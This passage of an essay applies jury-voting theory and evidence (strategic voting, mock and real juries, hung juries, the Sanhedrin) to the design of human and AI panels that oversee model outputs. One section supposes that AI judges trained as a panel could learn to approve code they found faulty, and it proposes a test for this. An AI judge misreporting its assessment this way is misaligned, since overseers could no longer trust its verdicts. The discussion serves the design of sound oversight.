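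Austen-Smith and Feddersen generalised the point in *Deliberation, Preference Uncertainty, and Voting Rules* (2006). In their model, members can share everything they know under a unanimity rule only if they all have identical preferences and everyone knows it. A human panel judging whether a chatbot should have refused a request would rarely meet that condition, because some members will worry more about harmful answers and others about unhelpful refusals. Each group then has a reason to exaggerate.

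### What happens when jurors can talk freely

A straw poll is a very limited kind of conversation. Gerardi and Yariv allowed any kind, including private messages and several rounds of discussion, and compared the outcomes possible under each voting rule. They found that the same set of outcomes is possible under every rule except the two that require unanimity, one to convict and the other to acquit. Each of those allows a smaller set. In theory, a jury of nine could require three, five or eight votes to convict without changing which outcomes are possible.

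In their proof, the jurors use the discussion to settle on a verdict and then all vote for it. Under a rule that needs eight votes out of nine, no juror can change the result alone, so nobody gains by breaking the agreement. Jurors decide what to reveal based on how it will affect the group's choice, and the number of votes required does not change that effect. Under a unanimity rule, however, one juror can block the agreed verdict when voting, so some agreements fail.

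The theorem compares which outcomes are possible under different rules, not how likely they are, so two juries that use different rules could still reach different verdicts. Some of the shared outcomes are also bad. A jury that ignores all the evidence and always acquits is in equilibrium under a majority rule, because no juror can change the verdict alone.

Jurors in this theory may also vote for a verdict they dislike because one vote can't stop it. Gerardi and Yariv show that the result doesn't depend on this behavior, provided that no juror wants the same verdict whatever the evidence. They argue that jury selection is supposed to remove such jurors. An AI oversight panel would need its own way to exclude such people, such as a reviewer who would approve any model to meet a launch date.

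### Testing the theory with real people

To vote as Feddersen and Pesendorfer predict, jurors must do the difficult work of reasoning about a situation that may never occur. In *An Experimental Study of Jury Decision Rules*, Guarnaschelli, McKelvey and Palfrey (2000) tested whether people do this, using laboratory juries of three or six. The juries decided by either majority rule or unanimity, and some could deliberate before voting.

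Many people voted strategically. Under unanimity, a large fraction of those with an innocent signal voted to convict, roughly as the theory predicts. But the juries convicted fewer innocent defendants under unanimity than under majority rule, the opposite of what the experimenters expected from Feddersen and Pesendorfer's work.

The two findings are compatible because unanimous verdicts are very sensitive to small changes in how people vote. Suppose six jurors have signals that are right 70% of the time, and q is 0.5. The theory predicts that 65% of jurors with innocent signals will vote to convict, and that the jury will convict 19% of innocent defendants. If only 50% of those jurors vote to convict, the jury convicts under 8% of innocent defendants. Guarnaschelli and colleagues explained both the individual votes and the verdicts with a model in which people usually choose the better option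 but sometimes make mistakes. Under unanimity, one juror's mistaken vote to acquit is enough to free the defendant, whether innocent or guilty.

That second effect may be why Breitmoser and Valasek (2017), in *A rationale for unanimity in committees*, say that majority rule outperformed unanimity in the same experiment. But for a designer who cares only about false approvals, the experiment supports unanimity as protection against that error. It also supports Feddersen and Pesendorfer's claim about how individuals reason, but not their warning that the protection will backfire.

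Goeree and Yariv ran a larger experiment, *An Experimental Study of Collective Deliberation* (2011), with 549 participants in groups of nine. The voting rules required five, seven or all nine votes, and some groups could chat by computer before voting. When groups couldn't chat, the rules led to different outcomes, broadly as the theory predicts. Chat removed most of these differences and improved decisions under all three rules.

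Some groups had conflicting preferences, so members could earn more by steering the others towards a particular choice. Most of these members told the truth about their evidence, although the theory predicts that they will hide or misreport it. In the earlier experiment, people also revealed much of what they knew in the straw poll, though less than Coughlan's model predicts.

Many people may dislike lying, which the models leave out. But participants in these experiments also gave up little by being honest. A lie could earn them only a little money, and they were unlikely to meet the other members again. A company's safety reviewer may have a career at stake, or may sincerely believe that a slight exaggeration will prevent a disaster. Goeree and Yariv's result is encouraging for panels of ordinary people with modest conflicts of interest, but much less so for panels of insiders.

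### When members care how they voted

In the experiments so far, people gained or lost only from the group's decision. Real panel members may also care about their own vote. Breitmoser and Valasek give the example of experts advising the US Food and Drug Administration, who may fear blame if they vote for a drug that turns out to have severe side effects. An expert may want the agency to approve a good drug but prefer that somebody else vote for it.

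Under majority rule, a member can exaggerate the evidence to persuade the others to approve, then vote against approval, expecting it to pass anyway. If several members do this, approval fails, and the discussion before the vote was misleading. Under unanimity, no member can leave the uncomfortable vote to others, so members have no reason to exaggerate the evidence.

Breitmoser and Valasek tested this with 186 people in Berlin. Each group had to work out whether the true colour was red or blue, and each member received a private signal that was right 60% of the time. Members then sent each other a one-word message, "red" or "blue", and voted. In one version, everyone earned 40 points if the group chose the right colour, and anyone who voted red earned another 10. When blue was correct, a member under majority rule did best by voting red while the others chose blue, which paid 50 points instead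 of 40. In another version, the right colour paid 35 points and a red vote 15.

Between 20% and 26% of participants followed this free-riding strategy under majority rule. They tended to report blue when their signal was red, and then voted red. Under unanimity, the estimated share was zero, and participants told the truth more often, paid more attention to one another's messages and were more likely to reach the best decision for the group. Breitmoser and Valasek believed this was the first experiment in which unanimity clearly beat majority rule. The *RAND Journal of Economics* published a later version of the study as *Strategic Communication in Committees with Expressive Payoffs* in 2024.

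The experiment used an unusual unanimity rule. If anyone voted red, the group's decision was red and the computer treated every member as having voted red, so everyone received the bonus, including those who had voted blue. Breitmoser and Valasek argue that the honest equilibrium also exists when only blue requires unanimity, but they didn't test that rule. They also point out that one naive voter can ruin a group's decision under unanimity, which is a serious weakness for any panel that recruits members of the public.

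According to the political theorist Schwartzberg, in *Democracy, judgment, and juries*, medieval courts adopted unanimity as a "moral comfort device" rather than to prevent wrong verdicts. Medieval Christians believed that condemning someone to a bloody punishment endangered the soul, and unanimity spared each juror from full responsibility. Schwartzberg thinks unanimity is a poor way of finding the truth and is never desirable. However, Breitmoser and Valasek's experiment gives a modern reason for sharing responsibility, because doing so made people honest.

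A company could use this finding when its internal reviewers vote on releasing a new model. If the company records each vote, a reviewer may worry about being known for approving a model that later caused harm, or for delaying a profitable launch. Requiring unanimity for release would stop reviewers from relying on their colleagues to cast the awkward vote. But it would work badly if the reviewers disagreed about how much risk is acceptable, since each would have a reason to slant the evidence.

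A panel could also give members a veto separate from an ordinary vote against a proposal. Breitmoser and Valasek cite Bouton and colleagues (2017), who show that letting members vote for either option or use a veto can do better than both majority rule and ordinary unanimity. A reviewer with mild doubts could vote no and let the majority decide, while one who had found a dangerous flaw could veto the release.

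### Do AI judges vote strategically?

There appears to be no published test of whether language models change their verdicts when they are told that a panel must be unanimous. An AI judge usually receives an output and some instructions and returns a verdict or a score, so it has little opportunity to adjust to the panel's rule. To vote like Feddersen and Pesendorfer's juror, it would have to be told that other judges exist and what decision rule applies. It would also have to prioritize the panel's verdict over answering its own question correctly, and reason about the situation in which its vote decides the outcome.

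A designer can remove most of these conditions. The simplest way is to leave the decision rule out of the instructions and have a separate program combine the verdicts. Asking each judge for a probability instead of a vote is even better, because the program can then pool the probabilities and apply a threshold based on how serious each kind of mistake is. This provides the benefit of an honest straw poll without requiring any judge to anticipate what the others will do, and the designer can change the threshold later without running the judges again.

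The rule is harder to hide from people, because panel members who serve together for months will learn from the outcomes how many votes it takes to block a decision. But they can still write down a private judgment, with a probability, before they hear anyone else's. If the panel's result comes from these records, members can vote strategically only by misstating their beliefs. Goeree and Yariv's participants mostly didn't do this, even when they had something to gain.

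Training could teach an AI judge to vote strategically even if nobody told it the voting rule. Suppose a developer trains judges as a panel and rewards them all when the panel's verdict is right. A judge's vote affects its reward only when it decides the verdict, so training would favour whatever vote works best in those cases. The judge could end up approving code in which it has found a fault, just as the juror with an innocent signal votes to convict. Rewarding each judge for the accuracy of its own vote would avoid this.

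An AI judge that did reason strategically might also reason badly. The juror's calculation assumes that the other eight votes are independent evidence, but AI judges often make the same mistakes, as Kohli's nine models did. A model that set aside its own doubts because eight similar models disagreed with it would give their agreement far too much weight.

Researchers could test for strategic voting cheaply. They could give a model the same piece of code several times, telling it in turn that its verdict is final, that a majority of nine judges will decide, or that all nine must approve. If the model consistently approved more often under the unanimity rule, that would suggest strategic voting, but it could also mean that the model had become less careful because other judges would check the code. To separate these explanations, the researchers could add a condition in which one judge's approval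 is enough. A model voting strategically would then become stricter, because its vote would matter only if all the others had rejected the code. A model that was merely relying on the others to catch mistakes would have no such reason to change.

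## What does a unanimity rule change in working juries and AI panels?

In the theory of strategic voting, a decision rule matters because it determines how votes become a verdict. In a real jury room, it may also change how long jurors argue, whom they listen to and what they end up believing. The US Supreme Court had to guess at these effects in 1972, when there was very little research on them.

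### From *Apodaca* to *Ramos*

Louisiana and Oregon allowed non-unanimous juries to convict people of serious crimes, and the Supreme Court had to decide whether the Constitution permitted this. In *Johnson v. Louisiana*, Justice White's majority opinion predicted that jurors would keep listening to a minority for as long as it had persuasive arguments, and that the only real change would be slightly fewer hung juries. The dissenters expected jurors to stop deliberating once they had enough votes, and thought any further talk with the minority might be "polite and academic conversation". Diamond, Rose and Murphy (2005) note in *Revisiting the Unanimity Requirement* that both sides cited the same study.

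The justices split 4 to 1 to 4 in the companion case, *Apodaca v. Oregon*, according to News Sniffer's archived news report *Supreme Court Bans Non-Unanimous Jury Verdicts for Serious Crimes*. Only Justice Powell thought that federal and state trials could have different rules, but his vote decided the case. As a result, people in two states went to prison on split verdicts for 48 years.

That ended in 2020 with the U.S. Supreme Court's *Ramos v. Louisiana*, which requires a unanimous jury to convict anyone of a serious crime. Justice Gorsuch's opinion said that Louisiana adopted its rule in 1898, at a convention that one committee chairman said was meant to "establish the supremacy of the white race". States could no longer openly exclude Black people from juries, and a week before the convention the US Senate had called for an investigation into whether Louisiana was doing so. The Los Angeles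 Times' *Supreme Court says unanimous jury verdicts are required for serious crimes* (2020) explains that the new rule let juries convict Black defendants even if one or two Black jurors voted to acquit. Gorsuch linked Oregon's rule change in the 1930s to the rise of the Ku Klux Klan.

England and Wales may have had similar motives. MOJO Scotland, a campaign group, cites a study by the charity Appeal, which concluded that English law began to accept majority verdicts partly because of a wish to dilute the influence of ethnic minority and working-class jurors.

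When ten of twelve votes are enough to convict, a jury can ignore its minority members. If a group makes up 10% of the population, most randomly drawn juries of twelve include at least one member of the group, but only 11% include the three or more needed to block a conviction. A jury of six that must be unanimous would protect the group better, because 47% of such juries include at least one member, who could block a conviction alone.

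### Mock juries under three rules

The *Ramos* opinion relied mainly on history, so it didn't settle who had been right about jurors' behaviour. Psychologists had started testing the 1972 predictions almost immediately. Reid Hastie, Steven Penrod and Nancy Pennington published one of the most elaborate tests in their 1983 book *Inside the Jury*. They gave 69 twelve-person mock juries the same criminal case, with four possible verdicts, and randomly assigned each jury a rule requiring twelve, ten or eight votes.

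According to Diamond and colleagues' summary of the results, juries that didn't have to be unanimous were more likely to be "verdict-driven". They tended to take a first vote within ten minutes and keep voting until enough people agreed. Juries that had to be unanimous usually delayed the first vote, discussed the evidence more thoroughly and took longer. Their members also rated the discussion as more thorough and their fellow jurors as more open-minded. Hastie and colleagues assigned the rules at random, so differences in the case or the people can't easily explain these results.

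The rule had less effect on how often each juror spoke. But juries that needed only eight or ten votes had shorter discussions, which gave quiet people less time to join in, so many more of their members contributed almost nothing.

Longer discussion doesn't usually overturn the majority. In 13 of the 69 juries across all three rules, the outcome differed from what most jurors, or the largest group of them, had wanted at the start. Four of those juries hung, and the other nine reached a different verdict. The 1972 dissenters were right about how jurors would behave, but this doesn't mean that a majority rule would often change the verdict.

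### Outvoted jurors in Arizona

Diamond and colleagues studied real jurors instead of volunteers. Between 1998 and 2001, the Arizona Supreme Court let them film 50 civil trials in one county, including the deliberations. The juries had eight members, and six votes were enough for a verdict. More than 95% of jurors agreed to take part, but many lawyers and litigants refused, so the researchers filmed only 22% of the eligible trials. The mix of case types in the filmed trials was close to the county's usual mix.

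Thirty-three juries were unanimous and one hung. The other 16 reached a verdict over the objection of at least one holdout, a panel member who keeps a minority view after most others agree. There were 31 holdouts in all.

Some juries behaved as Justice White had predicted. In one, seven jurors kept trying to persuade an eighth whose vote they didn't need, and they applauded when she joined them. Others behaved as the dissenting justices had feared. One foreperson asked the bailiff whether a juror who disagreed had to stay. When the bailiff said yes, the foreperson told the juror, "no offense, but we are going to ignore you."

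Jurors were well aware of the rule, and in 37 of the 50 juries somebody mentioned before the verdict how many votes they needed. This happened within the first ten minutes in six of the 16 juries that ended with holdouts, but only six of the 33 that ended unanimously. Mentioning the rule early may have discouraged jurors from settling their differences, although the numbers are small and a jury that was already divided had more reason to bring it up.

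The holdouts were similar to other jurors in age, race, gender, education and occupation, and they spoke about as much. Diamond and colleagues found no case in which a holdout's position depended on misremembering the evidence or misunderstanding the law. In one case, the majority misunderstood the law. They thought a property owner wasn't liable for an injury because he hadn't believed the site was dangerous. The holdout correctly pointed out that under the judge's instructions, the owner's belief didn't matter if the site really was dangerous. Once the majority saw that they had enough votes, they stopped discussing the instruction. If they had needed the holdout's vote, they might have asked the judge what it meant.

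While each jury deliberated, the judge wrote down the verdict he or she would have reached. In the trials with holdouts, the judge agreed with the jury's verdict in eight and with the holdouts in six. When the jury was unanimous, the judge agreed with it about 80% of the time. Judges can be wrong too, but these figures suggest that many of the outvoted jurors had reasonable grounds to disagree.

After the trial, jurors rated from 1 to 7 how thoroughly the jury had considered everyone's views. Jurors on unanimous juries gave an average of 6.2, compared with 5.8 for majority members on divided juries and 4.9 for holdouts. Their ratings of the other jurors' open-mindedness followed the same order, at 6.0, 5.1 and 4.4. Holdouts may have given lower ratings because they lost, but that can't explain why majority members also gave lower ratings than jurors on unanimous juries.

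Every jury in the study worked under the same six-vote rule, so the recordings can't show what a unanimity requirement would have changed. Harder cases seem less likely to have caused both the disagreement and the lower ratings, because the three groups of jurors gave similar ratings of how difficult and close their cases were, and Hastie and his colleagues had found the same pattern when they assigned the rules at random.

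### Sixty-four Scottish juries

Scottish juries used to be unusual in three ways. They had fifteen members, needed only eight votes for a verdict, and could choose "not proven" as well as guilty or not guilty. Not proven was an acquittal with the same legal effect as not guilty, and no legal definition distinguished the two. The Scottish Government's *Scottish jury research* (2019) tested all three features in the largest mock jury study yet done in the UK.

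In 2018, the researchers recruited 969 people in Edinburgh and Glasgow, who watched an hour-long film of a rape or assault trial. After the spare jurors were sent home, 863 people remained in 64 juries. Half the juries had twelve members and half had fifteen. Half could choose between two verdicts and half between three. Half needed a simple majority, while the others had to try to be unanimous. With two trials, that made 16 combinations, each assigned to four juries. Juries could deliberate for up to 90 minutes. After 70 minutes, a jury under the unanimity rule could return a verdict if no more than two members opposed it.

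| | Simple majority | Unanimity |
|---|---|---|
| Average deliberation | 37 minutes | 54 minutes |
| Jurors favouring guilty before discussion | 32% | 33% |
| Jurors favouring guilty after discussion | 32% | 20% |
| Juries that convicted | 6 of 32 | 1 of 32 |
| Juries that acquitted | 26 of 32 | 24 of 32 |
| Juries that hung | Not possible | 7 of 32 |
| Jurors who felt fully involved | 86% | 92% |
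| Jurors confident in the verdict, leaving out hung juries | 76% | 87% |

The difference in convictions is too small to be statistically significant with so few juries. The change in individual opinions is clearer. Under a simple majority, the overall share of jurors favouring guilty was the same before and after discussion, but under unanimity it fell by 13 percentage points.

These results don't show that unanimity always favours the defendant. The researchers had written both trials to be finely balanced, but 51 of the 64 juries began with a majority for acquittal, so jurors under the unanimity rule may simply have moved towards the initial majority view. They seem to have moved more easily towards acquittal, though. Of the 25 unanimity juries that began with a majority for acquittal, 24 acquitted and one hung. Of the six that began with a majority for guilty, one convicted and five hung.

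The Scottish Government report also questions whether jurors who changed their minds were persuaded by a better argument or just wanted to help the group finish. A unanimous verdict could therefore include several people who gave in. The confidence figures don't settle this, because they leave out seven unanimity juries that never agreed but include divided juries under the simple majority rule. They would therefore show higher confidence under unanimity even if the rule had no effect on anyone's confidence.

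The extra 17 minutes didn't broaden the discussion either. Juries raised about the same number of points of evidence on average under both rules, and unanimity juries weren't any better at discussing the law. The number of members who barely spoke was also the same under both rules, about two per jury, though it differed in Hastie and his colleagues' experiment. A one-hour trial may contain too few points for a longer discussion to find new ones, and the researchers recorded whether jurors raised a point, not how carefully they examined it. Still, the Scottish results are a good reason not to assume that a long deliberation was thorough.

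### Scotland's new rule

The Scottish Parliament's *Victims, Witnesses, and Justice Reform (Scotland) Act 2025* has since abolished the not proven verdict and raised the number of votes needed to convict from eight to ten out of fifteen. If jurors drop out during the trial, a jury of thirteen needs nine votes and a jury of twelve needs eight. A jury that doesn't reach the required number must return a not guilty verdict, so it cannot hang. The changes took effect on January 1, 2026, and Scottish Legal News' *LSS* (2025) reported that they cover jury trials in which the court had not read the charges to the jury before that date.

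The mock jury study had given the government a reason to change both rules together. After deliberating, 22% of jurors with three verdicts available favoured guilty, compared with 31% of those with two, so removing not proven could lead to more convictions. Support for guilty was highest in fifteen-person juries with two verdicts and a simple majority, which is the system Scotland would have had by abolishing only not proven. In the Scottish Government's *Abolition of not proven verdict* (2025), Justice Secretary Angela Constance called the combined reform "proportionate and balanced". The Week's *'Not proven' no longer* reported that the higher majority was an attempt to reassure defence lawyers.

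But the study didn't test the new rule. Its juries needed either a simple majority or near-complete agreement, and the new requirement of ten votes out of fifteen is between the two. As of June 2026, it was too early to assess the reform's practical effects, according to WS Society's *Victims, Witnesses, and Justice Reform (Scotland) Act 2025* (2026). The Act may eventually lead to better evidence, because Scotland's most senior judge can now allow researchers to ask real jurors about their deliberations.

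The direct effect of the higher threshold is easier to calculate. Suppose fifteen jurors are each right 70% of the time, make independent errors and never change their votes. Raising the threshold from eight votes to ten would reduce wrongful convictions from 5% of innocent defendants to about 0.4% and increase wrongful acquittals from 5% of guilty defendants to about 28%. This calculation leaves out any effect of the new rule on the jurors' discussion.

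The not proven verdict also shows a risk of giving a panel extra options. In the mock trials, 24 of the 26 acquitting juries that could choose not proven did so, and having the option made jurors less likely to support a guilty verdict even before they began deliberating. A designer who adds an "unclear" option for AI judges or human reviewers should check whether it also takes votes away from "unsafe".

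### A veto for AI judges

*Vibe Coding on Trial* (February 2026), by Ullah and Serwadda of Texas Tech University, gives every judge on an AI panel a veto. "Vibe coding" means describing a program in ordinary language and letting a model write it. The panel decided whether to accept each query that models wrote in SQL, a language for getting information out of databases.

Ullah and Serwadda first had 15 freely available models write database queries for 82 requests about an imaginary online shop. They ran each query on ten versions of the shop's database and counted it as correct only if its results matched those of a human-written query every time. This is much better than asking another model whether the query looks right, because very different queries can produce the same answer and similar ones can differ on a detail such as counting a customer twice. The six most accurate models then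 became the judges. *Vibe Coding on Trial* reports how every possible panel of one to six judges assessed the 492 queries that those six models had written.

| Judges | Possible panels | Wrong queries accepted | Correct queries rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6 | Over 60% for some judges, lower for stricter ones | Almost none for the lenient judges, many more for the strict ones |
| 2 or 3 | 35 | Just under about 60% for the best panels | Very few for the best panels |
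| 4 or 5 | 21 | Low, and similar across panels | More than for smaller panels |
| 6 | 1 | Continues the downward trend | Continues the upward trend |

"Best" here means the largest gap between the share of correct queries accepted and the share of wrong ones accepted. For the best single judge, the gap was just under 40 percentage points. Panels of two or three judges widened it only slightly while still accepting nearly all the correct queries, so even the best of them must have accepted roughly half of the wrong ones.

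Independent judges might have done much better. If three judges each accepted 60% of wrong queries and their mistakes were unrelated, all three would accept only 22% of them. The real judges probably missed many of the same faults, although adding a very lenient judge to a panel would also change little.

A panel's performance depended on which models it included as well as how many. Panels that included OpenAI's two models were often among the best, and those with weaker coders were often near the bottom. Meta's Code Llama, one of the weak models, accepted its own wrong queries at about the same rate as its correct ones. The strongest models seemed better at checking their own work.

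The rates for wrong queries should be read with some caution because five of the six models answered almost all the requests correctly. That left relatively few wrong queries to judge, and many of them probably came from the sixth model. Ullah and Serwadda also didn't test majority voting, so their results can't show that unanimity was the best way to use these judges.

### When a veto is worth having

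Ullah and Serwadda chose unanimity because accepting a wrong query can do more harm than rejecting a correct one. When the panel rejects a correct query, a person has to check it, but when it accepts a wrong one, a company may make decisions based on false figures without ever noticing.

Suppose a company receives 1,000 queries, 100 of them wrong. A single judge accepts 60% of the wrong queries and rejects 2% of the correct ones. A panel of five, where any judge can veto a query, accepts 20% of the wrong queries and rejects 15% of the correct ones. The panel lets through 40 fewer wrong queries but sends 117 more correct ones to a person. Ignoring the cost of running the judges, the panel is worth having if accepting a wrong query costs at least about three times as much as checking a correct one.

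If ten of the 1,000 queries are wrong, the same panel stops four more of them and rejects about 129 more correct ones. The veto is then worthwhile only if a wrong acceptance does at least about 32 times as much harm as an unnecessary check. That might easily be true for code that controls payments, but not for a chart in an internal newsletter. As the models that write code improve, the veto will become harder to justify for routine work.

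### What separate votes leave out

A unanimity rule raises the number of votes a jury needs for a verdict and gives the majority a reason to answer a dissenter they could otherwise ignore. When AI judges vote separately, the rule only raises the number of votes needed.

Suppose six AI judges assess a query that counts some customers twice. Five miss the mistake and approve the query, and the sixth rejects it. The panel accepts the query under majority rule and rejects it under unanimity, but the six votes are the same in both cases. The five judges never find out about the mistake. If the sixth judge had imagined the mistake, nobody would correct that judge, and under unanimity the panel would reject a good query.

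The Scottish mock jurors' votes depended on the rule. The two groups started with nearly the same opinions but ended 12 points apart. When panel members talk to each other, a dissenter may persuade the others or discover that she has misread something, so discussion can in principle reduce both wrong acceptances and wrong rejections. Adding a separate AI judge with a veto can only exchange wrong acceptances for wrong rejections, because the larger panel still rejects every query the smaller one rejected, including the correct ones.

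Judges who vote separately can't give in to the others just to finish, as jurors can. A human panel could try to keep some of that protection while still making the majority respond to objections. Three US states accept a non-unanimous verdict in civil cases only after six hours of deliberation. Time is a crude measure of deliberation, since jurors can wait it out, and the longer Scottish discussions didn't cover more evidence. An oversight panel could instead require the majority to answer a holdout's objection in writing before outvoting the holdout.

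AI judges could follow a similar procedure. A judge that rejects a query would name the fault, and the judges that approved it would each have to say whether the fault is real before voting again. In Ullah and Serwadda's experiment, the judges returned only "correct" or "incorrect", so a person checking a rejected query would have to find the fault themselves.

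## What do deadlock and full agreement reveal about a case?

A panel's votes contain more information than its verdict. A jury that splits six to six has probably heard a different kind of case from one that agrees within an hour. The designer of an AI oversight panel could use this by escalating cases that split the panel to a further or higher reviewer. That makes sense only if panels usually split because the case is hard and agree because it is clear.

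### Why juries hang

In the 1990s, some California communities reported that up to a quarter of their criminal jury trials ended in deadlock. Commentators blamed stubborn holdouts, racial conflict and jurors who refused to apply laws they disliked. But nobody had established a normal rate, and there was little research on the causes. Hannaford-Agor, Hans and colleagues (2002) investigated both questions in *Are Hung Juries A Problem?*, a study for the National Center for State Courts, a US research organisation.

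Researchers collected records from all federal courts and from 30 large, mostly urban counties. In the counties, an average of 6.2% of felony jury trials ended in a hung jury between 1996 and 1998. The rate ranged from 0.1% in Pierce County, Washington, to 14.8% in Los Angeles County. In federal criminal trials, the annual rate stayed between 2.1% and 3.0% from 1980 to 1997.

Comparisons of hung-jury rates between counties are rough because some courts counted a jury as hung if it failed to agree on at least one charge, and others only if it failed on every charge. According to a 2004 summary in the NIJ Journal, 13% of juries in the four courts that researchers studied closely hung on at least one charge, but only 8% hung on all of them.

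Those four courts were in Los Angeles, Phoenix, the Bronx and Washington, DC. Judges, lawyers and about 3,500 jurors filled in questionnaires about 382 trials. Among other things, they rated the evidence from 1 (strongly favoured the prosecution) to 7 (strongly favoured the defence).

| Average rating of the evidence | Jury mostly convicted | Jury hung on a charge | Jury mostly acquitted |
|---|---|---|---|
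| By jurors | 2.5 | 3.4 | 4.9 |
| By judges | 2.6 | 3.4 | 3.9 |

Jurors gave their ratings after the trial, so the outcome may have influenced their answers. But judges assessed the evidence while the jury was still deliberating, and they also rated hung cases as closer than convictions. On average, they estimated a 38% chance of deadlock for juries that later hung and 19% for juries that reached a verdict. Deadlock therefore depends at least partly on the case.

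Hannaford-Agor and colleagues also read everything they had on the 46 trials with hung juries and identified a main cause in 43. The main cause was weak evidence in 27 trials. In one assault trial, for example, all the jurors found the victim hard to believe, and they split six to six. Doubts about police witnesses were the main cause in seven trials, concerns about the fairness of the law or its result in another seven, and complexity in two. Badly run or quarrelsome discussion contributed to 13 deadlocks but was never the main cause. Nobody repeated the classification independently, so the exact numbers are less reliable than the overall pattern.

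About half of the deadlocked juries ended with at least three members in the minority, so the lone holdout is less typical than films suggest. A jury's racial, gender and economic mix had no measurable relationship with deadlock.

These findings support having a person review cases that divide an AI oversight panel, but they don't show that the person must judge the same material better than the panel did. The evidence may be too weak for anyone to decide, so the reviewer might help more by running the disputed program or finding a missing document than by rereading the arguments.

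### What courts do with a deadlock

Judges usually tell a deadlocked jury to keep trying. Many use a version of the Allen charge, named after an 1896 Supreme Court case, to ask jurors in the minority to reconsider because most of the others disagree with them. Critics say this puts social pressure on holdouts without giving them a new reason to change their minds. The American Bar Association recommends a milder instruction addressed to all the jurors.

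Hannaford-Agor and colleagues had information about what judges did in 57 trials where the jury reported trouble.

| Judge's response | Jury reached a verdict | Jury hung on at least one charge |
|---|---|---|
| No help | 8 | 8 |
| Allen-type charge | 10 | 10 |
| More legal instructions | 6 | 7 |
| Further argument by the lawyers | 0 | 4 |
| Other help | 0 | 4 |

Half the juries that heard an Allen-type charge reached a verdict, the same proportion as among juries that got no help. Judges may have saved the charge for the most stubborn deadlocks, so this doesn't prove that the charge has no effect. But it offers little support for a practice that risks producing false agreement.

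Arizona introduced a more promising approach in 1995. A deadlocked jury there can tell the judge which issues divide it, and the judge can then let the lawyers present more evidence or argument on those points. Judges reported that this often worked, but no Arizona judge reopened a case during the study. Lawyers argued further in four trials, all in Los Angeles, and each jury still hung on at least one charge. Four trials are too few to show whether the approach works, and none of those juries heard new evidence.

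If the deadlock continues, the judge declares a mistrial. Nine counties had records of what happened after 453 hung juries. In 32% of the cases the defendant pleaded guilty, in 22% the case was dropped, and in 32% a new jury heard it. Of those new juries, 69% convicted, 19% acquitted and 8% hung. These proportions are almost the same as for first trials.

If the case alone determined whether a jury hung, many more of the second juries would have hung too. Who happens to sit on the jury must also matter, although lawyers may have improved their cases and prosecutors probably dropped some of the weakest ones. An AI panel's split could also be partly due to which models happen to be on it, so a designer could have a few different models judge a case before sending it to a person.

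### When a failure to convict should count as a decision

In most US states, a jury split eleven to one is hung whether the majority favors acquittal or conviction, and the prosecution can retry the case. The U.S. Supreme Court requires unanimity for a conviction but not for an acquittal. Only Oregon has different rules for the two, allowing a final acquittal on ten votes out of twelve.

Povilonis (2026) argues in *Nonunanimous Acquittals* that other states should follow Oregon in letting juries acquit without a unanimous vote. The prosecution has the burden of proof, so it has failed when ten of twelve jurors have a reasonable doubt. Yet under the usual rule, it can retry the case if it persuades just one juror. Mississippi tried Curtis Flowers six times for the same crime, and he spent two decades in prison although no conviction stood.

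Whether the change would free many guilty people depends on how retrials end when the first jury leaned towards acquittal. The 69% conviction rate doesn't show this, because it also includes retrials where the first jury leaned towards guilt. If second juries usually convict after a ten-to-two vote to acquit, either the first juries were too cautious or the second ones were too harsh, and it would be hard to tell which.

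Povilonis's argument applies to AI oversight when one side has to prove its case. Suppose a developer must show a panel that a program is safe before releasing it. If the developer can keep submitting the same program to new panels, a faulty program will eventually pass by chance. One with a 20% chance of passing each panel has a 67% chance of passing at least one of five, if the panels' errors are independent. A panel's failure to approve a program should therefore count as a rejection until the developer changes the program or produces new evidence. Asking more judges is still reasonable if the designer fixes their number in advance and counts all their votes.

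### Agreement that hides disagreement

Jurors can join a unanimous verdict without being convinced by it. Jurors in the same four courts also said what they would have decided as a "one-person jury". *A Jury of One* (Waters and Hans, 2009) compared these answers with the juries' outcomes in 367 trials, including those that hung. In 38% of the trials, at least one juror would have reached a different result from the jury. The figure rose to 46% or 54% under other definitions of the verdict in trials with several charges.

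About one in ten jurors, 351 in all, disagreed with the majority. Of these, 82 held out and helped to hang their juries. The other 269, about three times as many, disagreed privately but voted with the majority.

Some of the 269 jurors may not have given in. They might have reported the verdict they preferred before the discussion, or the one they would have liked if they could ignore the law. Over 40% of the 269 said they had changed their minds during deliberation. But they were also more likely than other jurors to say they had too little time to express their views.

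Jurors who privately favoured acquittal held out 35% of the time, compared with 12.5% for those who privately favoured conviction. This is reassuring for defendants, because doubts about guilt are more likely to show up in the vote than doubts about innocence. But most jurors who privately favoured acquittal still didn't hold out.

A human oversight panel can reveal some of this hidden disagreement by recording private votes before and after discussion. If all nine members approve an output both times, their agreement means more than if they were split five to four before discussion.

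### The court that acquitted when everyone voted guilty

The Sanhedrin, the court that tried capital cases under Talmudic law, was much more suspicious of agreement. It sat with 23 or 71 judges and needed a majority of one to acquit but two to convict. But if every judge voted to convict, the accused went free. The medieval scholar Maimonides explained that a capital court must include someone who will argue for the defendant, and a court that starts out unanimous has nobody to do it.

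Dewan's *When Consensus Acquits* gives another explanation, based on the risk that somebody controls the court. The easiest way for a ruler to use the court against an enemy is to order all the judges to convict. A controlled court would therefore convict unanimously, while a single dissent suggests that the judges were free to disagree.

In Dewan's model, there is a probability λ (lambda) that all n judges are under control and vote to convict whatever the evidence. Otherwise they vote independently, and each is right with probability p. An observer sees only k, the number of votes to convict. If at least one judge dissents, the court must be free, and the vote is this many times as likely for a guilty defendant as for an innocent one:

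L(k) = (p / (1 − p))^(2k − n)

Each vote to acquit simply cancels a vote to convict. But a unanimous conviction can come from either kind of court, so the formula for it is different:

L(n) = ((1 − λ)pⁿ + λ) / ((1 − λ)(1 − p)ⁿ + λ)

Suppose there are nine judges, each right 70% of the time, and the defendant is equally likely to be guilty or innocent.

| Votes to convict | Probability of guilt if the court is certainly free | Probability of guilt if there is a 1% risk of control |
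|---|---|---|
| 5 | 70% | 70% |
| 6 | 93% | 93% |
| 7 | 98.6% | 98.6% |
| 8 | 99.7% | 99.7% |
| 9 | 99.95% | 83% |

If there is a 1% risk that the court is controlled, a unanimous vote is weaker evidence of guilt than a vote of six to three. Nine free judges with this accuracy would all convict a guilty defendant only 4% of the time, so about a third of unanimous convictions would come from controlled courts, where the votes are no evidence of guilt. A risk of about 1 in 11,000 is enough to make nine votes to convict weaker evidence than eight.

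Whether this justifies an acquittal depends on the probability of guilt the law requires. If the law required 90%, the court should convict on six, seven or eight votes and acquit on nine. If 80% were enough, it should convict on nine as well.

Dewan also argues that the Sanhedrin's rule would discourage rulers from taking control of the court, because a forced unanimous vote would free their enemy. A ruler could order one judge to dissent, but the court made this harder by recording each judge's reasons and reconsidering the case overnight.

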